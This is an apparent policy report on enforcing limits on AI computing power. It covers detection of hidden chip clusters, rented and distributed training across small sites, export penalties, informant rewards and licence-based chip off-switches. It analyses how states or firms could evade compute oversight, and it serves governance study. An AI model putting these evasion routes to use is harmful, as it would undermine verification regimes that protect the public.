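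Building permits and plans help in a similar way, though small sites generate fewer of them. Plans are probably most useful at sites already on the register, because the easiest place to hide chips may be next to declared ones. A hidden hall of 1,000 H100s at a site with 10,000 would add only 10% to the power bill, and satellite images would show one large data centre, as expected. Inspectors would have to compare the plans with the rooms and follow the cables and cooling pipes to see whether any led behind a wall.

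### Six layers, three of which rely on people

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six "layers" of checks, each largely independent of the others:

| Layer | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices that copy traffic between chips | Strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Unsolved technical problems |
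| Programmes for whistleblowers | Depends on how loyal the staff are |
| Interviews with staff | People may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Hard for other countries to confirm |

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself. This is doubtful for the devices and sensors when a cluster is hidden, because inspectors can install them only at sites they know about. Security features inside the chips would help if every chip had to report regularly, since a missing report would raise suspicion. Until such reporting is in place, finding hidden sites depends on the three layers that involve people. These are also the closest to ready, because governments already run whistleblower programmes and spy agencies. The proposal covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, so clusters of a few hundred are outside its scope.

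The more people know about a hidden cluster, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 20 people know, there is an 18% chance that at least one will report it within a year. If 200 know, the chance is 87%. The 1% is invented, and a government would choose its staff for loyalty, so the real chance could be much lower. But a large cluster needs builders, electricians, cooling engineers, technicians and researchers, and larger sites need more of them.

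Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreigners checking on another country, for clusters of 16 H100s or more. They rate satellites as very useful to foreigners only for clusters of at least 10,000 H100s. For a government searching its own country, they rate whistleblowers as only somewhat useful, presumably because the government can demand sales records and send inspectors. To find small private clusters, they suggest undercover purchases, in which officials pose as buyers or sellers of chips. They consider this impractical across borders because it would intrude on another country's sovereignty.

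*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also concludes that outsiders can learn only part of the picture without a country's cooperation. Satellites and spies can show roughly what the country is investing in chips and power, but not reliably what its computers are doing. The report proposes that states actively prove compliance, but this works only for the sites a state admits to having.

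### Data centres under the sea

Teague and colleagues considered the more exotic possibility of a cluster of 100,000 H100s in sealed pods on the seabed. Microsoft kept 864 servers underwater off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander runs commercial pods near Hainan, but neither project comes close to that size.

Researchers found that an underwater cluster would be hard to detect once it was running. In most coastal waters, currents would dilute the heat until the surface temperature change was smaller than the sea's natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometres away, so they would usually have to be inside the host country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms also hum at the same frequencies.

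Building it would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the heavy power cables that the pods need. Governments can track these ships and watch the few shipyards able to make the pods. Repairs would also attract attention. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Common faults require someone to unplug and reconnect a part by hand.

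Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would do better to put its cluster in a mine or an ordinary industrial building. This seems right. A search is most likely to succeed during construction, which brings in outside contractors, unusual deliveries and new power lines, all within a year or two. A state that built its secret site before an agreement began would already be past the riskiest stage.

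### How long a cluster has to stay hidden

A hidden cluster matters only if it can finish something important before anyone finds it. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take at half their peak speed, and the deadline for registering them under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| H100s | Power | Registered by | Time to reach the treaty's training limit | Time to match Grok 4's training run |
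|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 MW | Day 100 | 117 days | 160 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Day 10 | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | Day 1 | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | Day 1 | 3 hours | 58 days |

For clusters of up to 10,000 chips, the deadline for detecting each one falls just before it could complete a forbidden run. If inspectors found a 1,000-chip cluster two weeks late, the run would already be over, and someone could have copied the finished model file elsewhere.

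Small clusters are a much smaller threat under a rule aimed at the largest models. A cluster of 1,000 H100s is easy to hide but would need 16 years to match the computing used to train Grok 4. A cluster of 100,000 could do it in two months but is the hardest to hide. Based on the same table, detection therefore looks hopeless if the limit is low and fairly promising if it is high. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing needed for dangerous capabilities, so the limit would have to keep falling, and they think finding hidden sites would be the first part of enforcement to fail.

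### Rented machines outside the audit

A company can also move its work while every chip stays where the register says it is, most simply by renting capacity elsewhere. Suppose an AI company has a million H100-equivalents and promises to use no more than 15% of them for research that makes its models more capable. Auditors check its records and find exactly 150,000 on that work. But a subsidiary has rented another 100,000 from a cloud company abroad and uses them all for the same research. The true figure is 250,000 out of 1.1 million, or about 23%. The register and the audited records are both accurate, but neither covers the rented capacity.

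A partner could also train a model on its own cluster and send it to the company, which would then have no computing bill for auditors to find. Like the American rule on remote access, an audit of AI developers would have to count computing that others did on a company's behalf.

The balance test for chips could be adapted for rented hours. Cloud companies would report the hours they sold to each large customer, customers would report the hours they bought, and a regulator would compare the two. Reports from the few American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power would cover most of what is available to rent. But the test would miss sellers in countries that did not take part. Resellers would also have to report, or the regulator could not trace the hours to the customers who used them.

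Without such reports, a customer can spread its work over several cloud companies and stay below the reporting threshold at each. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) explains that a training run is easy to split this way because each provider can train a copy of the model on part of the data. A provider might become suspicious if a group of its chips regularly exchanged large amounts of data with the same outside addresses. But it could rarely tell what was at those addresses, and competing providers are unlikely to share warnings unless a law requires it.

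Running finished models is even easier to divide among sites than training, because each answer is a separate piece of work. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that many small sites could together do as much of this work as one large site without any of them crossing a threshold. It also points out that a licence tied to one country loses its force when each country hosts only a fragment of the work. As a fallback, it proposes governing the chips themselves.

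### Training one model in many places

Large companies already train AI models across several sites because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a much larger run, using 10 gigawatts across 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

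In a training run spread over many sites, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites combine their changes to keep the copies identical. This requires sending so much data that, over a home internet connection, each exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take about eight days, and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

Researchers have greatly reduced this traffic. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind researchers, lets each site take many steps alone before the sites combine their results. Other methods send only the largest changes, in rounded form. A group of volunteers used both approaches to train a model, Covenant-72B, over the ordinary internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sites exchanged results once every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold. Together, the two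 techniques reduce the traffic by a factor of more than 4,000.

The runs themselves are still small:

| Model | Parameters | Training operations | Share of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6×10<sup>22</sup> | 1/8,000 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | about 3×10<sup>23</sup> | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8×10<sup>23</sup> | 1/1,000 |

Covenant-72B scored about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023. It did slightly better on a broad test of knowledge and slightly worse on some tests of common sense. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that it ran on about 20 sites with eight B200 chips each, or about 160 chips in total. A single frontier system, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has 550,000 Blackwell chips, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*.

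A later run, Orion-100B, has more parameters than Covenant-72B and reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre, Cruz reports in *Orion-100B*. But it used only 48 A100 chips, according to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. At the speed Cruz gives, those chips would need more than three years to match the computing used to train Covenant-72B. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how close these projects are to the frontier.

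Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the computing used in decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year, against five-fold for frontier models. If both trends held, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because volunteers are unlikely to assemble enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2×10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, or 4% of the computing used to train Grok 4.

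This is reassuring about volunteers but has little bearing on a government, or a company with billions of dollars, that already has the chips and wants to keep its sites small. What matters for them is how much work they lose by spreading the chips out. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a single cluster for the same result, and 20 sites about 1.8 times as much. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume almost no loss, so that their scheme will still work if methods for spreading out the work improve. They conclude that inspections must cover small data centres as well as large ones.

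Some kinds of training lose even less from being spread over many sites. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Most of the computing goes into the practice, which many machines can do separately. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project, did this across more than 800 sites. A rule that counts only the first, communication-heavy stage of training would miss a growing part of the work.

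*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if these trends continue, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Runs the size of Covenant-72B are already undetectable, since no one could have found them from the air.

### Adding up linked sites

The legal answer is to treat connected sites as one, as both the American rule and the draft treaty do.

These rules should work against large companies. A network like the one in Epoch AI's example needs permits, construction crews and thousands of kilometres of dedicated cable, and one operator schedules the work across its sites.

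The 160 chips used to train Covenant-72B had less than half the combined computing power that triggers the American rule, so nobody would have needed a licence. The draft treaty is much stricter, and a single site with eight B200s would have had to register. Someone who used smaller sites would escape registration unless inspectors could prove that the sites were working together.

Proving that separate sites were training one model together would be difficult. Covenant-72B's sites had different owners and never needed to connect to one another. Each uploaded its results to a commercial storage service, and the others downloaded them. An inspector at one site would see what looked like an ordinary customer sending files to a storage company. That company's records might show the whole pattern, but only to an investigator who already knew which accounts to ask about. Detecting the exchanges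 from internet traffic would also be hard, because most traffic is encrypted and sites may communicate infrequently. INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that training spread across small sites could have evaded the institute's own draft treaty. The treaty always prohibited such training, "but forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable", because the owner of one small site could deny being part of anything larger. MIRI has since added a memory limit to the treaty's limit on computing power, because each site usually has to hold a complete copy of the model. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites, with technicians visiting each of them.

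A simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) suggests that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training limit using sites too small to require registration. The simulation relies on experiments with at most 16 sites and models of up to 16 billion parameters, so its results for very large runs are uncertain. It also assumes that the developer has plenty of good data and up to two years to work undisturbed. Rahman rates chip tracking, whistleblower programmes, limits on unregistered hardware and ordinary intelligence work as the most effective countermeasures, and considers monitoring internet traffic and restricting connection speeds probably useless.

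Chip tracking does well in this ranking because spreading work over many small sites wastes computing. A developer who does this needs more chips than one with a single cluster, so more chips are missing from the count. A rule that counts linked sites together lets a court punish the whole operation once someone has exposed it, but it is much less useful for finding the operation.

### The odds at each size

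The odds in this part are judgements based on the size limits described above and a small number of smuggling cases. An intelligence agency might know enough to revise them substantially.

A cluster of a few hundred chips would probably stay hidden for years if its owner could trust the staff. Perhaps nine in ten such clusters would never be noticed through satellite images or power records, and the main risks of exposure would be an employee who talked or a seller's records. Such a cluster could cross the American threshold for remote access. A cluster of 750 H100s could exceed the treaty's training limit in 16 days, though it would need 21 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4.

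A government probably has a better than even chance of hiding a site with several thousand chips for a year. A smuggler's chances are worse, because smugglers need customers. A site with 5,000 H100s would draw about 7 megawatts, which is below the level at which satellite detection works well, but it would need more than three years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. Repairs and staff changes would make the site much harder to keep secret for that long than for one year.

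A single new site with hundreds of thousands of chips would probably be noticed before it was finished. The chance of keeping one secret from a major intelligence agency for a year might be one in ten, or higher if the owner converted an existing smelter or cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious and think nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is concealing them.

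The most worrying case is a government that divides 100,000 H100s among the twenty sites that Scher and Thiergart imagined. Each site would be too small for satellites to pick out reliably. Allowing for the computing lost by spreading out the work, the twenty together could match Grok 4 in about three and a half months. The chance of staying hidden that long is close to even, since the government would need reliable staff at every site. It would also need 100,000 untracked chips. The 1.5% of the world's chips left untracked under Plan A would be three times that many, while a register that missed only 50,000 would leave too few for the project.

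## What can be done when a breach is found?

American officials can punish people and companies within reach of American law and stop the next delivery, but they cannot seize the Gigabyte rack in Shanghai. Suppliers can also stop deliveries, and informants can help officials act sooner. The diverted chips still work, though, so some researchers want to build the response into the chip itself.

### Fines, prison and denial orders

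A person who deliberately breaks American export law can face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation, according to *Penalties*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can also impose civil fines, which in January 2025 had a maximum of $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The fixed amount rises each year with inflation.

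For AI chips, the higher limit on fines is nearly always twice the value of the sale. A server with eight H100s costs about $200,000 at $25,000 a chip, so the maximum fine for selling one is about $400,000. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at the Commerce Department, says the fines are too low to deter violations, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. The newspaper compares them with the maximum for military exports, which is $1.2 million per violation. Adopting that figure would change little for AI chips, because it is more than twice the value only for sales below $600,000, the price of three servers.

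In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making machines, paid the maximum fine of $252 million for sending $126 million of machines through South Korea to a blacklisted company in China without a licence. The German company Bosch reported its own unlicensed shipments to Huawei and in June paid $36 million, half the value of the goods. Both settlements appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026).

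Epoch AI's middle guess is that a quarter of smuggling comes to light. If officials catch that share of diverted sales, a seller that paid the maximum penalty each time would lose, on average, half the value of its illegal sales. This is far more than a distributor normally earns, so it should deter a company with assets and a reputation. It will not deter a front company, which can close before BIS imposes the penalty. Prosecutors can charge the people behind the front company, but they still have to get them into court, and one of the three people charged in the Supermicro case has not appeared.

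Fines are also slow. Applied Materials paid its fine more than three years after its last illegal shipment. BIS can act much faster with a temporary denial order, which can bar a company from all American exports for up to 180 days. It can issue the order without first hearing from the company, and can renew it. Other businesses are then prohibited from taking part in export transactions with that company. After a conviction, the Commerce Department can deny export privileges for up to ten years and revoke existing licences.

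### Blacklists and whole countries

A company on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist, needs a licence to receive American goods, software or technology, and BIS will probably refuse it. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* notes that even spare parts become harder to get. BIS can list a company without proving a crime, and it listed Megaspeed because of a risk of diversion.

Politics can delay a blacklisting. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the Commerce Department took another 17 months to blacklist the company. Until then, the department had blacklisted no companies since October 2025. *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, in The Business Times, reports that the department had held off on blacklisting more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising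 tensions with Beijing.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues that the Megaspeed listing will hardly affect its supply of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department left out a designation called Footnote 4, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. This seems right, since National Law Review confirms that BIS kept that rule in November 2026, so the gap would matter mainly for weaker chips.

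Officials can also pressure a government. Under the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may respond by restricting imports, adding licence requirements for chips or lowering the country's status in the export-control system. It may also blacklist the foreign companies and people involved.

It is unclear what counts as tolerating evasion. In June 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry said that the country's data centres were free to decide whom to lease to, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips*. A data centre that rented chips to a Chinese company could therefore have been following Malaysian law while doing what Washington now wants to stop. Import restrictions would also hurt Malaysian exporters that have nothing to do with AI chips.

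### When the supplier stops delivering

A chipmaker can refuse a sale without proving a breach. In late November 2026, about a week after the new rule took effect, Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* cites sources who did not know whether the halt was temporary. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) cites a source who said there was a way to release the delayed servers but gave no date.

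Cloud companies in the region need licences but say nobody has told them how to apply. The halt has also affected businesses that nobody has accused of smuggling. Shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian power and engineering contractor, fell 17% on 26 November, while the wider Malaysian market rose. Firmus Grid, a cloud company backed by Nvidia, plans two Malaysian data centres to support OpenAI and has agreed to rent computing power in the region to Meta. The rule exempts American companies that receive chips themselves, but this does not help OpenAI or Meta if Firmus Grid cannot get the servers.

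Some of the damage falls on business the rule was meant to stop. Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, planned to rent computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Bankers have stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project.

Halting chip shipments does the most harm to companies still waiting for chips. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, warned that new projects might never be completed, while existing data centres could be less affected, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. A company that received its servers last year and sent half of them to China would lose only its next order.

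Suppliers also have a financial reason not to use this power. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, though that includes some sales to Taiwan and China. It acted only when new rules made shipping legally risky, so the threat of American penalties was probably a large part of the reason.

### Paying informants

Congress is considering the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would create a programme at BIS to reward and protect people who report illegal exports. In the House version, an informant whose original information led to a fine above $1 million would receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. People who are not American citizens would qualify, which matters because much of the smuggling takes place in Asia. An employee punished for reporting could sue the employer.

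A House committee voted 43–1 for the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The Senate passed its own version unanimously in May (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The bill was still pending in the House on 11 June (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026).

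On a fine the size of Applied Materials', an informant would receive a reward of between $25 million and $76 million. The $1 million minimum would include small schemes, since a sale of about 20 H100s could bring a fine of that size.

Under the bill, BIS would pay informants only from fines it had collected. Someone who exposed a front company with an empty bank account would receive nothing, so the bill would mainly reward employees of solvent companies, such as server makers and distributors. Congress could fix this by paying a smaller fixed sum for tips that led officials to recover chips. Informants might also wait years for the money. Rewards would probably do little to expose a cluster run by a hostile government, which could punish an informant's family.

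### Chips that need a licence to run

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by James Petrie in which a chip stops working unless it periodically receives a new licence. The chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Ten thousand blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

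Combined with a compute register, such a scheme could work as follows:

1. The chip produces a random number, and its owner sends the number and the chip's identifier to the licence issuer.
2. The issuer looks up the chip in the register and checks that its holder has answered recent location checks or shown the chip to an inspector.
3. If the record is in order, the issuer signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence for a set amount of computing.
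4. The blocks check the signature against a public key built into the circuitry and add the new amount to the chip's allowance.
5. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the blocks stop their circuits and the chip fails.

The random number is new each time, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. Another version, from the research organisation RAND, would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance, so 1,000 smuggled chips would do the work of ten licensed ones. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which shows that the commercial part of the idea is practical.

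The main advantage of licensing is that officials can stop a smuggled chip without finding it, by refusing to renew its licence. A chip that never responded to a location check would stop working once it had used up the computing its licence allowed.

If each licence covered 30 days of work, a smuggler could use the chips for up to 30 days after the last renewal. In that time, 100,000 H100s could do about half the computation used to train Grok 4. But 1,000 H100s can exceed the draft treaty's training limit in 12 days, so licences would have to cover much less work to enforce the treaty. A fault at the issuer could then stop honest owners' chips within days.

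No working prototype of these off-switches exists. The paper rates them as technically plausible but needing research. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the new chips would take about four more years to become widespread. If companies started now, licensing would be widespread between about mid-2032 and late 2034. Rapid growth in computing capacity could shorten the wait, since new chips would soon outnumber old ones, but the tens of millions of chips sold before then would still work without a licence.

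A chip could also limit how much data it exchanges with others, so that nobody could join thousands of them into a training cluster. BIS once asked for comments on a limit of one gigabyte a second between chips outside an authorised group. No such chips exist, and the limit might not achieve much, because separate sites trained Covenant-72B together over the ordinary internet, where few connections are that fast.

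*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combines several of these tools into a worldwide "Compute Pause Button". Chips would stop automatically after a fixed number of operations. A chip can count its own operations but cannot detect how many other chips are working on the same model, so the limit would need reliable reports from all of them.

### Who could switch the chips off

A system that can stop millions of chips is an attractive target for hackers and a threat to any country that buys the chips. Even the suspicion of such a system can reduce sales. In August 2025 Nvidia told suppliers to pause production of the H20 after the Chinese government urged companies not to buy it, according to Today.Az's *Nvidia halts production of China-specific AI chips amid regulatory pressure* (2025). VnEconomy's *Nvidia cho tạm ngừng sản xuất chip H20* reports that Beijing suspected the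 chip had a backdoor, and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stopped ordering it pending a security review. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so security was probably only part of its reason for discouraging H20 purchases.

The hacking objection is weaker against licences than against a remote shutdown command. An attacker who stole the secret key could unlock smuggled chips but could not use it to stop other people's chips. To stop those, the attacker would have to block licence renewals, and owners could keep working until their allowances ran out. By contrast, a forged shutdown command could stop chips immediately.

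Owners might also attack their own chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that commercial cheats will look for software flaws, which existing protections can largely handle. A well-funded criminal group could measure a chip's power use to discover its secrets, or disturb its voltage while it checks a licence. According to the paper, Petrie's small blocks probably don't leave enough room for defences against these attacks. A government would do better to hide a flaw in the design or at the factory, which would affect every chip made, than to alter thousands of chips one by one.

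The paper therefore proposes that tampering should be expensive and leave evidence that inspectors can find. That standard is reasonable for export control but weaker for a treaty, because inspectors might find the evidence only after the owner had finished the forbidden work.

The political objection is harder to answer. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, cannot remotely switch off a country's reactors. Some researchers suggest that several governments should control the licences together. Requiring every government to approve each licence would let any one of them stop everyone's chips by refusing, while requiring them all to agree before stopping a chip would let a government that cheated protect itself. A majority vote would avoid both problems, but a Malaysian data centre would still depend on the votes of foreign governments. Nobody has designed such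 a system in detail, and buyers who disliked it could buy Huawei chips instead.

### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a way to make diverted chips less useful for training. For about ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train new AI models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. The plan assumes that the United States and China would both want this pause if each could confirm that the other was complying. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus.

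Someone who smuggled one of the new chips could still use it to answer questions, but not to train the next frontier model efficiently. Holliday says the chips could also block any model that had not passed safety standards.

Limiting chips to approved models may be more important than limiting them to inference. A cheat could run the practice stage of reinforcement learning, which takes most of the computing, on thousands of inference-only chips and update the model on a few older chips. If the inference-only chips ran only approved models, they would reject each updated version. But somebody would have to approve the models and hold the key that unlocks them, which raises the same objection as licensing.

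Scher and Thiergart rate inference-only chips as moderately feasible and estimate that they need one to four years of further development. They note that owners could probably adapt some current inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort.

The older chips would remain the main weakness. Governments would have to find and register most of them and check that nobody was using them for training. Fithian thinks the scale of frontier training makes this manageable. Training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and he says it would be very hard to do that while pretending to use the chips for something else.

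That is less reassuring if the chips are missing from the register. If the GPT-6 Astra chips were as powerful as B200s, 100,000 of them would equal about 227,000 H100s. A register that missed 1.5% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 would miss roughly four times that much computing capacity. A cheat would still have to collect enough of the unregistered chips, power them and hide them for months, but the pause would depend on searching for hidden clusters, as the other treaty proposals do.

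### When a government breaks an agreement

If China and the United States agreed to limit AI training, neither could fine the other. The side that found a breach could demand an explanation and an immediate inspection, then ask the other to shut down or destroy the chips involved. If the other refused, the side that found the breach could stop supplying chips and chip-making machines, or withhold licences if the chips needed them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it could also suspend or end a two-party agreement after a serious breach.

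Threatening to end the agreement may be the least useful response to a breach, even though it is the most obvious. If both governments signed because they considered large training runs dangerous, a government that resumed its own runs would add to the danger. A threat to do something smaller, such as suspending data sharing or demanding more inspections, would be more believable because it would be easier to carry out.

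Cutting off a country's chip supply would take time to have an effect, because the country would keep the chips it already had. If its computing capacity had been growing 3.3-fold a year, the world average, then after a year without deliveries it would have about 30% of the capacity it would otherwise have reached. By then, a large hidden cluster could already have finished a frontier training run.

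Late discovery limits every response. The draft treaty requires updates to its register only every 90 days, and the smugglers' shipments to Shanghai took a year or more to become public. After that long, the other side could demand the chips but could never be sure it had found every copy of any model already trained on them.

If a breach is discovered only after the model is finished, the response should target the hardware the violator could use to run it and train the next one. Running a model for millions of users, or as thousands of agents, takes a lot of computing. The two governments could also agree beforehand which breaches would lead to which responses. An unregistered server might require a corrected form, while a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s might require opening every large site to inspection. Otherwise they would have to negotiate the response while the violator kept working.

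### Speed, innocent victims and detection

The times in the table are rough judgements based on the cases and estimates above.

| Tool | Who holds it | Time to take effect | Cost to the innocent | Must someone find the breach first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine or prosecution | US government | Years | Low | Yes |
| Temporary denial order | US government | Probably days or weeks | Low if the evidence is good | Yes, or strong signs of one |
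| Blacklisting | US government | Months or years | Moderate | No, a serious risk is enough |
| Action against a country | US government | Probably months | Very high | Yes, a pattern of evasion |
| Delivery halt | Supplier | Days | High | No |
| Informant reward | Government and insiders | Tips can be quick, payment takes years | Low | No, it helps to find the breach |
| Chip licence | Licence issuer | Days or weeks, once the chips exist | High if the issuer fails | No |
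| Inference-only chips | Chipmakers and governments | Years | High for people who train models | No |
| Treaty response | Other governments | Weeks to years | Depends on the response | Yes |

The fastest improvement the government could make is to find breaches earlier. If officials caught half of diverted sales instead of a quarter, the average cost of smuggling would rise as much as if Congress doubled the maximum fine. Officials could also stop later deliveries to the same buyer, such as those Gigabyte kept making to its Malaysian customer.
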